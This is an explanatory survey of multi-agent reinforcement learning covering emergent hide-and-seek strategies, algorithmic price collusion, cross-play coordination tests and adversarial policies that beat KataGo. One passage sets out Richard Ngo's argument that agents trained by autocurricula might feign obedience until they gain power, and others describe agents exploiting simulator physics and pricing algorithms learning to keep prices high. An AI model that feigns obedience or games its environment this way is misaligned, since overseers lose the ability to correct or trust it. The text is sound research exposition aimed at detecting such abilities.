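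After that, the hiders earn +1 per step if all of them are out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earn the opposite. Agents also lose 10 if they go too far outside the play area. They get no direct reward for using boxes, ramps or locks. All agents shared one network, trained through self-play using PPO and a centralised critic. Their behaviour went through six stages.

| Stage | Who learns it | Strategy | Episodes since the start |
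|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both teams | Running away and chasing | From the beginning |
| 2 | Hiders | Building a shelter from boxes and locking them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers | Using a ramp to jump into the shelter | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders | Moving the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers | Climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
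| 6 | Hiders | Locking every box before building | After stage 5 |

The hiders needed only about 10 million episodes to learn to counter the ramps, but the seekers then needed about 270 million to counter that defense. Baker and colleagues had expected stage 4 to be the last, and a developer who stopped training at 200 million episodes would probably have thought so too. The reward wasn't a reliable sign of new skills either. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock all the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time.

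The paper shows three training runs, too few to say how repeatable the sequence is. Even if all three went through the same six stages, up to 63% of training runs in general might not, by the same calculation that bounds unseen failures.

### What surprised the designers

Agents can ride boxes, which Baker and colleagues call box surfing, because the simulation lets them apply a force to themselves whether or not they are touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and grabs it can therefore drive it around. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies. Agents also exploited inaccuracies in the simulated physics.

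In a variant of the game, the seekers earned a reward only for collecting food, and the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes.

### Would exploration alone have been enough?

The agents might have learned to use boxes through exploration alone, without competition. To test this, Baker and colleagues trained agents with intrinsic motivation, which rewards exploration for its own sake. Their main version counted how often an agent had visited each state and rewarded the agent for reaching states it had rarely visited.

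When the count covered only the positions of the boxes, the agent moved boxes a lot. When it covered everything that one to three agents could observe, the boxes moved much less, and a method designed for such detailed observations did only slightly better. The developer therefore had to tell the agents which part of the world was interesting, but didn't have to in hide-and-seek. Movement is a crude measure of useful behaviour, but the videos support the same conclusion. According to OpenAI, the hide-and-seek agents built shelters, while the exploring agents moved objects around with no apparent purpose.

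### Mixed results on new tasks

Baker and colleagues then tested whether the skills carried over to five new tasks in the same kind of world. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with agents trained by count-based exploration and agents that started from scratch. They trained all the agents further on each task, except in the counting test, where they trained only a new output layer.

| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
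|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both others |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both others |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both others |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight behind a wall | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as from scratch, but slower to learn |

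The last result is the most surprising, because these agents had already built shelters in millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skill was too entangled with the rest of the game for the agents to reuse it. An ability that a developer sees during training may therefore not appear when tested in another setting, at least with only a little extra training.

Abilities can also disappear. Agents from stage 1 were extremely good at the counting task, far better than agents from any later stage. Performance on the task of locking a box and returning rose with every stage, and agents from stage 6 did 20% better than those from stage 1.

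### Communication that nobody designed

Agents can also learn to signal one another. Baker and colleagues cite four studies from 2016 to 2018 in which communication emerged from multi-agent reinforcement learning.

Suppose one forager can see which of two bushes has fruit, and its partner can't. The first forager has a light that does nothing in the game. If both earn a reward when the partner picks the bush with fruit, they can learn that "on" means the left bush and "off" means the right one. The reward doesn't depend directly on the light, but using it as a signal raises the partner's success rate from 50% to 100%.

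A developer can detect whether agents are communicating through the light by replacing its signal with a random one. If the success rate falls back to 50%, the light was carrying information. The light's meaning is a convention, so a second training run may produce the opposite code. Agents could also signal through any other action that others can observe, so removing the light may not prevent communication.

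### Does the reward still control what agents want?

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that autocurricula could weaken developers' control over what agents want. His argument has four steps:

1. Training a generally capable agent takes a long sequence of tasks. Designing them by hand is hard, so developers may let agents create tasks for one another.
2. Much of the selection pressure then comes from the agents' interaction. Agents that compete for virtual food might learn how their world's physics works, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions.
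3. The reward therefore doesn't directly name the most capable behaviour. Such skills are hard to recognise and reward, so developers will choose rewards mainly because they encourage competition and cooperation.
4. If most behaviour doesn't depend much on the particular reward, changing the reward gives developers only weak control over the agents' motives.

Ngo worried most about motives like gathering resources, which are useful in almost any such environment. Suppose developers later fine-tune an agent with this motive to run a company. The agent might lose the motive, or it might work out that the best way to gather resources is to feign obedience until it has more power. Ngo thought the second was more likely because it requires only one extra inference, while losing the motive means removing something that long training had reinforced.

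Ngo suggested rewarding agents for following human instructions during the long training phase, which drew most of the objections. One critic replied that selection would favour agents that satisfy the letter of an instruction. If developers tell agents to jump and select those that stay off the ground longest, the agents may learn to jump off cliffs. A second critic objected that agents which already want resources could learn to follow instructions in order to get them, as in the company example. Ngo answered that the instructions would come much earlier in training, and that developers could choose ones that conflict with the agents' existing motives. The second critic also said that the problem isn't specific to multi-agent training.

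These objections don't refute the four steps, and the second even supports Ngo's conclusion. The move from step 3 to step 4 is weaker, because a reward can determine what agents use a skill for without naming the skill. When Baker and colleagues gave hiders an extra reward for eating food while hidden, the hiders built their shelters around the food. When the food could appear over a larger area, the hiders ignored it and built small shelters for themselves.

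Other variants support Ngo's claim about behaviour. Agents still learned to build with boxes when only food earned reward. In that game, the trapping strategy took from 35 to 140 billion samples to appear, depending on the penalty for standing near the walls, but it barely changed. None of these experiments measured motives, so they test only the claim about behaviour.

The argument also leaves out how much control developers have through the environment. Removing the walls reduced the number of stages from six to four, even though the reward stayed the same. Baker and colleagues say the game's possible strategies are limited and that agents probably won't get beyond the sixth stage. Ngo had much richer worlds in mind, where it would be harder to know what the environment allows.

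### Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

Abilities the reward does not name can also have economic effects. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two competing firms that set prices by Q-learning. Each algorithm's reward was its own firm's profit. The algorithms couldn't communicate, but each based its next price on both firms' last prices.

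With $p_i$ the price of firm $i$ and $p_j$ that of its rival, firm $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_j)/0.25} + 1}$$

and earns $(p_i - 1)\,q_i$, since each unit costs 1 to produce. If the firms meet only once, the Nash equilibrium price is about 1.473. The price that maximises their joint profit, the monopoly price, is about 1.925. The algorithms chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, so each had a table of 225 states and 3,375 values to learn. They chose at random at first and then explored less and less.

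Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule and ran each 1,000 times. Nearly all runs settled, typically after hundreds of thousands of periods. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% at every setting, where 0% is the profit at the Nash equilibrium and 100% is the monopoly profit.

Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period to find out why neither firm undercut the other. Its rival cut its own price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. They interpret the rival's price cut as punishment. They point out that economists don't count high prices alone as collusion, which also requires a system of rewards and punishments that makes undercutting unprofitable.

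Whether punishment can work depends on the discount factor $\delta$, which was 0.95 in the main setting. At the monopoly price, each firm earns about 0.337 per period. A firm that drops its price to 1.66 for one period earns 0.412. If its rival then charges the Nash price forever, the most the firm can earn is 0.223 per period. Undercutting doesn't pay if

$$(1-\delta)\cdot 0.412 + \delta \cdot 0.223 < 0.337,$$

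which holds for $\delta$ above about 0.4. When Calvano and colleagues lowered $\delta$ to 0.35, the profit gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and rounding to the 15 available prices could account for up to 12 points of that. The gain also fell as they added firms, but remained substantial with three or four.

### How much depends on the algorithm

A Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it charges. If it last tried a low price when its rival's price was also low, it may go on underestimating what that price would earn long after the rival has raised its price. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that short-sighted algorithms learn competitive prices if they also calculate what every other price would have earned. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the algorithms in this study explored mechanically, and that algorithms which explore at random do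 learn genuine collusion. Later surveys confirm that the algorithm's design matters. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) reports the same contrast between full feedback (on every price) and partial feedback (on only the price charged), and *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) lists the exploration schedule among the design choices that differ between studies.

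Agents can arrive at high prices without being able to punish each other. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple programs can do so by estimating demand wrongly, and *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) reviews other cases in which sellers ignore their competitors' prices. For example, suppose a seller with no costs sells $10 - 2p + r$ units, where $p$ is its own price and $r$ its rival's. The Nash equilibrium price is 3.33. If both sellers happen to test the same prices at the same time, each observes sales of $10 - p$, concludes that customers are less sensitive to price than they are, and charges 5, the monopoly price. The first paper's results don't depend on this exact synchronisation.

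### New doubts about the punishment

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the environment of Calvano and colleagues. The average price was about 1.775. When one learner was forced to cut its price, its rival's price also fell in 1,013 pairs, so the pattern Calvano and colleagues found is easy to reproduce. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then froze the policies and looked for evidence that the pattern is punishment.

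When one agent was forced to raise its price instead, which benefits its rival, the rival's price still fell in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, the frozen policies led back to the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 states, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Pairing agents from separate training runs lowered the average price to about 1.53, which removed 80% of the increase over the Nash price.

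The most direct test was whether undercutting is profitable. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues would predict. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best possible plan against each frozen partner, allowing deviations to last many periods, and found that it increased discounted profit by 17.5% on average. They conclude that prices stay high because the agents never try the profitable deviations.

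This seems to conflict with the original study, where about half the runs in a representative setting reached a Nash equilibrium along the path of play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that Calvano and colleagues checked only single-step improvements. Training also differed, since most of the new pairs stopped after a fixed 2 million steps. In five pairs trained until their policies were stable, the gain was still 10.4%, but that is too few pairs for a precise estimate.

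With a finer grid of 200 possible prices instead of 15, the price increase fell from 64% to 23% of the way to the monopoly price. But each agent's table then has 8 million values, and the agent makes only 2 million updates, so at least three quarters of the values never change. The smaller increase was measured after a fixed amount of training, and longer training might raise prices again.

### Faster learners and real markets

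In the original study, convergence typically took 850,000 periods, or 97 years if prices change every hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a newer algorithm, soft actor-critic, which can choose any price and uses neural networks to generalise between similar ones. It could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years. In 36% of the tests, learned punishments made a one-period deviation unprofitable. The tests didn't include longer deviations, so they don't rule out that the longer plans that were profitable against Q-learners would also be profitable here.

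Evidence from German petrol retailing fits the simulations. Frick reports that average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors both adopted pricing algorithms, but didn't change significantly when only one did. However, we can't tell from prices alone whether the algorithms punish one another. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) adds that most research on algorithmic collusion covers markets with two firms, while theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion is harder with more firms.

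### A procedure for finding unnamed abilities

A developer can look for unnamed abilities before and during training. The two cases show what each step would have caught.

Researchers can start by listing every action the environment permits, along with the objects and situations in which it works, and then trying the combinations with a scripted agent. In hide-and-seek, the list would include "grab a box while standing on it, then move", and a single test would have revealed box surfing. The list would also include pushing seekers who can't move. But it wouldn't have shown which of the many possible combinations the agents would use. In the pricing game, the list would show that agents can react to a rival's last price and that punishment can be profitable at a discount factor of 0.95. It could easily miss high prices that come from errors in learning.

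A developer can next train agents in small versions of the planned run. Baker and colleagues also trained agents in a simpler world with a single room, and these went through the first four stages. A developer would have learned about shelters and ramps from that run, but not about box surfing. Reducing the amount of training data per update can hide even more, since agents with the two smallest batch sizes never reached stage 4. An ability that appears in a small version is therefore known to be possible, but its absence is only weak evidence that the full run will lack it.

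Removing one element at a time can then show what each ability depends on, though Baker and colleagues' results show why this isn't always enough.

| Team size | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 per team | Random | 6 |
| 1 per team | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 per team | None | 4 |
| 1 per team | None | 2 |

Reducing the team size alone makes no difference, but when the walls are also removed, it eliminates two further stages. A developer should therefore remove the most important elements in pairs as well as individually. In the pricing game, the natural element to remove is memory. If prices stay high when agents can't remember past prices, punishment isn't necessary for high prices. Calvano and colleagues mention an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak of firms that choose quantities, in which short-sighted algorithms without memory restricted output even more than algorithms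 that could punish.

During the full run, checkpoints need to be frequent enough to catch short stages. In hide-and-seek, the defence against ramps appeared only about 10 million episodes after ramps were first used, so checkpoints 50 million episodes apart could have missed the period in between. Frequent checkpoints would also have preserved the early agents that were good at counting. But checkpoints can't show what comes next. Those between 110 and 380 million episodes might have contained no sign that box surfing was coming. Checkpoints of pricing agents would show when prices began to rise but not why.

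The final step is to test the checkpoints for each ability by name. For pricing agents, this means forcing price rises as well as cuts, and calculating the best long-term plan against each frozen policy. These tests would have caught the problems that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found. Testing is harder for an outsider who doesn't know the firms' costs. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a simulation in which an audit missed high prices for this reason. In the game of Calvano and colleagues, for instance, a price of 1.775 would be perfectly competitive if each unit cost about 1.35 instead of 1.

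For hide-and-seek agents, testing whether seekers can get into a locked shelter is better than testing whether they can use a ramp, because it would also detect box surfing. But the test would have to run inside the game, because shelter building carried over poorly to a new task. It also would not have detected the hiders that trapped the seekers in a corner, because they didn't need a shelter around the food.

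## Testing agents with partners and opponents they never trained with

An agent can meet behaviour outside its training run that its training data don't contain. For example, two robots might learn to pass each other on the left, with one still passing on the right once in 1,000 meetings. A million meetings then include about 1,000 of these exceptions, and if the other robot collides every time, it loses only 0.1% of its reward, so training does little to correct the mistake. Once its partner always passes on the left, the examples stop, and the robot's network extrapolates from other situations when it meets a robot on the right. The training reward doesn't reveal the problem because it's averaged over the same meetings.

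In a shared task, a developer can test for such gaps by pairing the agent with partners from other training runs. In a competitive game, the developer can train a new opponent solely to beat the agent.

### Cross-play and the lever game

Suppose a developer trains a two-player team $S$ times with different seeds. Let $J(i,j)$ be the average return when the first player comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$. The average self-play and cross-play scores, as Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define them, are

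$$\text{SP} = \frac1S \sum_i J(i,i), \qquad \text{XP} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} J(i,j)$$

The gap between the two shows how much of the team's success depends on the players having trained together.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the gap with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, both get its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine levers pay 1.0 and one pays 0.9. In self-play, an agent learns to pull one of the 1.0 levers and scores 1.0 with its own partner. Nothing distinguishes those nine levers, so which one it learns to pull depends on chance. Two separately trained agents therefore match one time in nine and average 0.11. They would have scored 0.9 if both had chosen the 0.9 lever, but an algorithm that maximises the team's own score would never choose it.

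A developer who trains only two seeds has a one in nine chance of seeing a perfect cross-play score here. With three seeds, there is a 69% chance that no two agents match, in which case the measured average would be 0. More seeds help, but less than the number of pairs suggests. Eight seeds give 28 pairs, but at most four of them can be chosen without reusing a seed. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each seed in only one pair per setting when they calculate margins of error. They also warn that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, as they do in the lever game, so a few seeds can miss a cluster.

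### Other-Play

Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, makes it pointless for agents to rely on arbitrary choices. It changes self-play as follows:

1. The developer lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways to relabel states, observations and actions without changing the rules or rewards. In the lever game, these are all reorderings of the nine 1.0 levers.
2. At the start of each episode, the program draws a random relabelling for each agent.
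3. Each agent observes and acts through its own relabelling. What one agent knows as lever 3 may be lever 7 to the other.
4. An ordinary learning algorithm updates the policy from the shared reward.

Formally, if $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the second player's policy after relabelling, the method looks for

$$\arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

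Suppose both agents choose the odd lever with probability $p$. They then match on it with probability $p^2$. When both choose from the other nine, they match one time in nine however strongly each prefers a particular lever, because the relabelling scrambles that preference. The objective is therefore

$$0.9\,p^2 + \tfrac19 (1-p)^2,$$

which is 0.11 at $p = 0$ and 0.9 at $p = 1$.

In tests with 30 seeds, Other-Play agents coordinated on the odd lever both in training and with partners they hadn't trained with. But the formula shows that this isn't guaranteed. The odd lever gives a higher expected reward than the others only if the partner chooses it more than about 11% of the time. A learner that starts by choosing all ten levers equally often chooses it 10% of the time, so small steps towards higher reward would lead it to the worse solution.

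### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning addresses another source of misunderstanding, the inferences agents draw from each other's actions. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, explain it with a game in which Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess. The team gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. If he quits instead of guessing, the team gains 0.5. Alice can signal with a light at no penalty, remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, which loses the team 5 points, or quit, which gains it 1.

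In self-play, the agents learn a code for the light and score 10. As with the foragers' light, separate runs can produce opposite codes, so agents from different runs score 10 in about half of the pairings and −10 in the rest, for an average of about 0.

Off-belief learning trains a new policy $\pi_1$ on the assumption that all past actions came from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, while all future actions will come from $\pi_1$. If $\pi_0$ acts at random, the method works like this in the pet game:

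1. Bob interprets the light as if Alice had chosen at random, so it tells him nothing. A guess would be worth 0 on average, and he quits for 0.5.
2. If the barrier is gone, he can see the pet. This is information whatever Alice's reasons were, so he guesses correctly and gains 10.
3. Alice expects Bob to act this way. The light is worth 0.5 to her, quitting 1, and removing the barrier $10 - 5 = 5$, so she removes the barrier.

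The team scores 5 in self-play and in cross-play. In general, if $h$ is everything an agent has seen and done, the value of action $a$ is

$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(h)}\big[\,r(\tau, a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\,\big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a full history, including the hidden information, and $\tau'$ is the history after the next move. The belief $\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(h)$ gives the probability of each full history if everyone had played $\pi_0$ so far, and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the value of playing $\pi_1$ from then on. In larger games, a neural network learns the belief. The program then samples hidden states from the learned belief, simulates the next moves with $\pi_1$, and trains on the simulated result.

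Hu and colleagues prove that in turn-based games of limited length, this process has exactly one solution for a given $\pi_0$ and a fixed, positive amount of randomness in the policy. At the last move, the value of each action depends only on the belief, which $\pi_0$ fixes. These values determine the policy at the last move, which determines the values at the move before, and so on back to the start. Developers who agree on $\pi_0$ should therefore get the same policy, apart from training errors, without any other contact.

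They can also repeat the process with $\pi_1$ in place of $\pi_0$. A level 2 agent assumes that a sensible level 1 player took the past actions, so it can infer that a partner who avoids a promising move probably has information against it.

A unique solution may not be a good one, as the lever game shows. Both players move at once, and in one-step games like this the method is identical to self-play. The paper's remedy is to have the players move in turn, without showing the second player the first's choice. The second player then assumes that the first chose at random, so a 1.0 lever is worth 0.10 to it and the odd lever 0.09. It picks one of the nine 1.0 levers, the first player does the same, and they average 0.11. Other-Play can do much better here because it exploits the difference between the odd lever and the rest.

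### Scores in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They try to play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or rank. Players can also agree on extra meanings for hints, such as "if I point out a colour, play your newest card". A partner who doesn't know the convention may play the wrong card.

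The 2021 paper compares the methods in two-player games. Its plain self-play agents, called SAD, come from the 2020 study and use different networks, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With an agent that hints by colour | With a bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (plain self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
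| k-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The plain self-play agents are nearly perfect with the partners they trained with but almost useless with new ones. The k-level agents, which learn to respond to a chain of simpler players, score the same with both, but only because they are mediocre with everyone. A developer should therefore report both scores as well as the difference.

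Agents from different Other-Play runs score well together, but they score only 4.05 with the agent that hints by colour. Hu and colleagues explain that Other-Play runs consistently learn to hint by rank. Swapping two colours leaves Hanabi unchanged, and Other-Play relabels colours in this way during training. Colours and ranks aren't interchangeable, because players must play the ranks in order, so the relabelling can't remove a convention that favours one over the other. If every seed learns the same convention, cross-play between seeds can't detect it, so the developer also needs partners trained differently.

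Other features of training can matter as much as the method. In the 2020 study, Hu and colleagues gave some SAD agents the extra task of predicting which cards they could safely play or discard. This raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 17.65. Other-Play alone raised it to 15.32, and the two together raised it to 22.07. Without the extra task, cross-play was almost perfect between the simplest Other-Play networks and fell as the networks became more complicated.

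### From seeds to separate developers

Two companies that implement the same method will differ in the details of their code as well as their random seeds. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters by varying details such as the learning rate schedule and how the networks are initialized. They trained 176 Other-Play policies on the game Yokai, using 22 versions of the code, and discarded the 11 versions that did badly even in self-play. Partners from the same version scored 4.89 on average (95% interval 4.61 to 5.17), and partners from different versions scored 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94).

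This supports the usual practice of testing only across seeds, but the evidence covers just one method in one game. One team also wrote all 22 versions, whereas separate companies could interpret the method differently, for instance by listing different symmetries.

Developers may also be able to improve cross-play by rewarding randomness more strongly. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) proves that with enough of this reward, an idealised learner reaches the same joint policy from any starting point in any cooperative game. This resembles the result by Hussain and colleagues that enough exploration leaves only one equilibrium. In experiments with PPO, the size of the reward strongly affected cross-play in Hanabi, Overcooked and Yokai. Randomness also lowered self-play scores, but having the trained agents always take their most likely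 action often made up for this. This approach gave the best cross-play between seeds in Hanabi at the time, though the paper gives counterexamples where it doesn't find the best policy that strangers could share.

### Hanabi with human partners

For the 2020 study, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, with standard errors of about 1.2. Teams lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. In the 20 comparisons with the same deck, the Other-Play agent's team scored higher in 15, tied in 2 and scored lower in 3. These scores include the points a team had when it lost its last life. The usual rule gives such a team zero, which would lower both averages.

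The self-play agent in this test averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed, more than twice its score with people. A high cross-play score therefore doesn't show that an agent will do well with humans, though a low one is good evidence that it will struggle with partners it never trained with.

Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces bots that imitate human Hanabi players, built using a large set of human games. Developers can test their agents with the bots online but can't download the bots to train with. The team released only 3,079 human games, to encourage methods that need little human data.

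Agents can already play better with strangers than expert humans can, at least under some conditions. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two agents that learned partly from human play with experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. All players had random usernames, and the agents waited before moving so that their speed wouldn't reveal them. Both agents outscored the experts across a range of partners. The experts did clearly better when they played with one another, although each of these groups had few games. Many advanced players normally play with people they know and refine their conventions between games, so the test didn't suit their strengths.

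### New partners in new kitchens

In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and earn points by delivering dishes. Researchers usually train and test agents in the same five kitchens. One has a ring-shaped corridor, where the cooks can walk clockwise or anticlockwise but will block each other if they go in opposite directions.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) reports that self-play can produce good partners if the agent trains in many kitchens instead of one. Its agents worked with humans and with agents trained with other algorithms, in kitchens they had never seen. A habit like "always walk clockwise" may be less useful when the layout keeps changing, so the agent may have to learn more general ways of cooperating.

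Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that variety in the environment isn't always enough. In a simple task where two agents have to meet at one of two goals, agents trained this way coped with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained by the paper's own method, which has two stages:

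1. Train several self-play agents across many environments, and save an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of each.
2. Freeze these checkpoints and train a new agent with partners drawn from them, again across many environments. The new agent also has to predict what it will observe next, which partly depends on its partner.

In Overcooked, 73 people played with this agent and five other agents in two of the standard kitchens. They scored significantly more with it than with any of the others, rated it as more adaptable, and found it less frustrating. It had never trained in those two kitchens, but four of the other agents had. In 100 more unseen kitchens, agents that had trained in only one kitchen failed.

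The frozen partners were not especially varied by the paper's own measure of how differently partners act in the same situation. They averaged 0.30 across the five kitchens, compared with 0.31 to 0.43 for the partners in three older methods. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered cross-play performance, so part of the improvement comes from how the agent learns about its partner rather than from the choice of partners. Zhang and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the prediction task helps.

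In other recent work, the agent adjusts during the game. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the agent estimates which type of partner it has and switches its response accordingly. It coordinated well with people in a demanding version of Overcooked, but the paper's claim covers only new partners whose strategies resemble those in training.

Good results in Overcooked may also predict little about performance on other tasks. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) points out that the five standard kitchens offer only onions and a single recipe. An agent has to infer where its partner is going but never what it is trying to cook. Agents also usually score lower with people than with other agents, as *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found, partly because people vary in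 how well they know the game. A forecast based only on cross-play will therefore tend to overestimate performance with people.

### Searching for an opponent that wins

In a competitive game, the equivalent test is the one that measures exploitability, with a frozen agent (the victim) and a new opponent that trains to beat it (the adversary). If $u(\mu, \pi)$ is the adversary's average payoff with policy $\mu$ against victim $\pi$, and $v$ is its payoff at equilibrium, then the victim's exploitability satisfies

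$$\max_\mu u(\mu, \pi) - v \;\ge\; u(\hat\mu, \pi) - v$$

for any adversary $\hat\mu$ that the search finds. The search therefore gives a lower bound. Suppose a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and the players take turns to go first, so that $v = 0.5$. An adversary that wins 97% of games proves an exploitability of at least 0.47, where the maximum is 0.5. One that wins 30% proves nothing, since a better adversary may exist.

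In 2020, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used this kind of attack on simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete through self-play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) write in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the adversary in such environments can often win just by causing small changes in the victim's actions. But the robots were not very skilled, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that this left open whether stronger agents would have the same problem.

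### How KataGo lost to a player that amateurs can beat

Wang and colleagues chose to attack KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was the strongest publicly available Go program and had learned through self-play, with training equivalent to running one V100 GPU for more than 15,000 days.

The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access. The adversary started from a random network and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against early, weak checkpoints of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

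The first adversary took only 20 chip-days to train, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It did this by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Once KataGo had a simple rule against early passing, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

The researchers repeated the search against the version with the new rule. After about 2,200 chip-days, or 14% of the chip-days used to train KataGo, they had a second adversary with a different strategy. This adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

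Searching further ahead helped KataGo, but not enough. The table shows results against the original version, without the rule on passing. Search is measured in visits, the number of positions KataGo considers for each move.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home computers. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals, so a rating based on ordinary games does not reveal KataGo's weakness.

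People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the trick against several other Go programs. The adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it hadn't trained against. A developer therefore can't assume that keeping a model private protects it, since an attacker may find a weakness in a similar public model and then use it against the private one.

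### Three attempts to defend KataGo

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each one. The first, which KataGo's developer had introduced in December 2022, started a small share of self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. The researchers suspected that the convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, had trouble recognising large rings.

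| Defended agent | New attack | Agent's search (visits) | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on attack positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on attack positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack by the last adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
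| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Each of the first two defences worked against the attacks it was designed for. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against earlier adversaries, but a new adversary could still beat it with a slightly different ring. Humans hardly notice these differences and find all the variants about equally easy to defend against. In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

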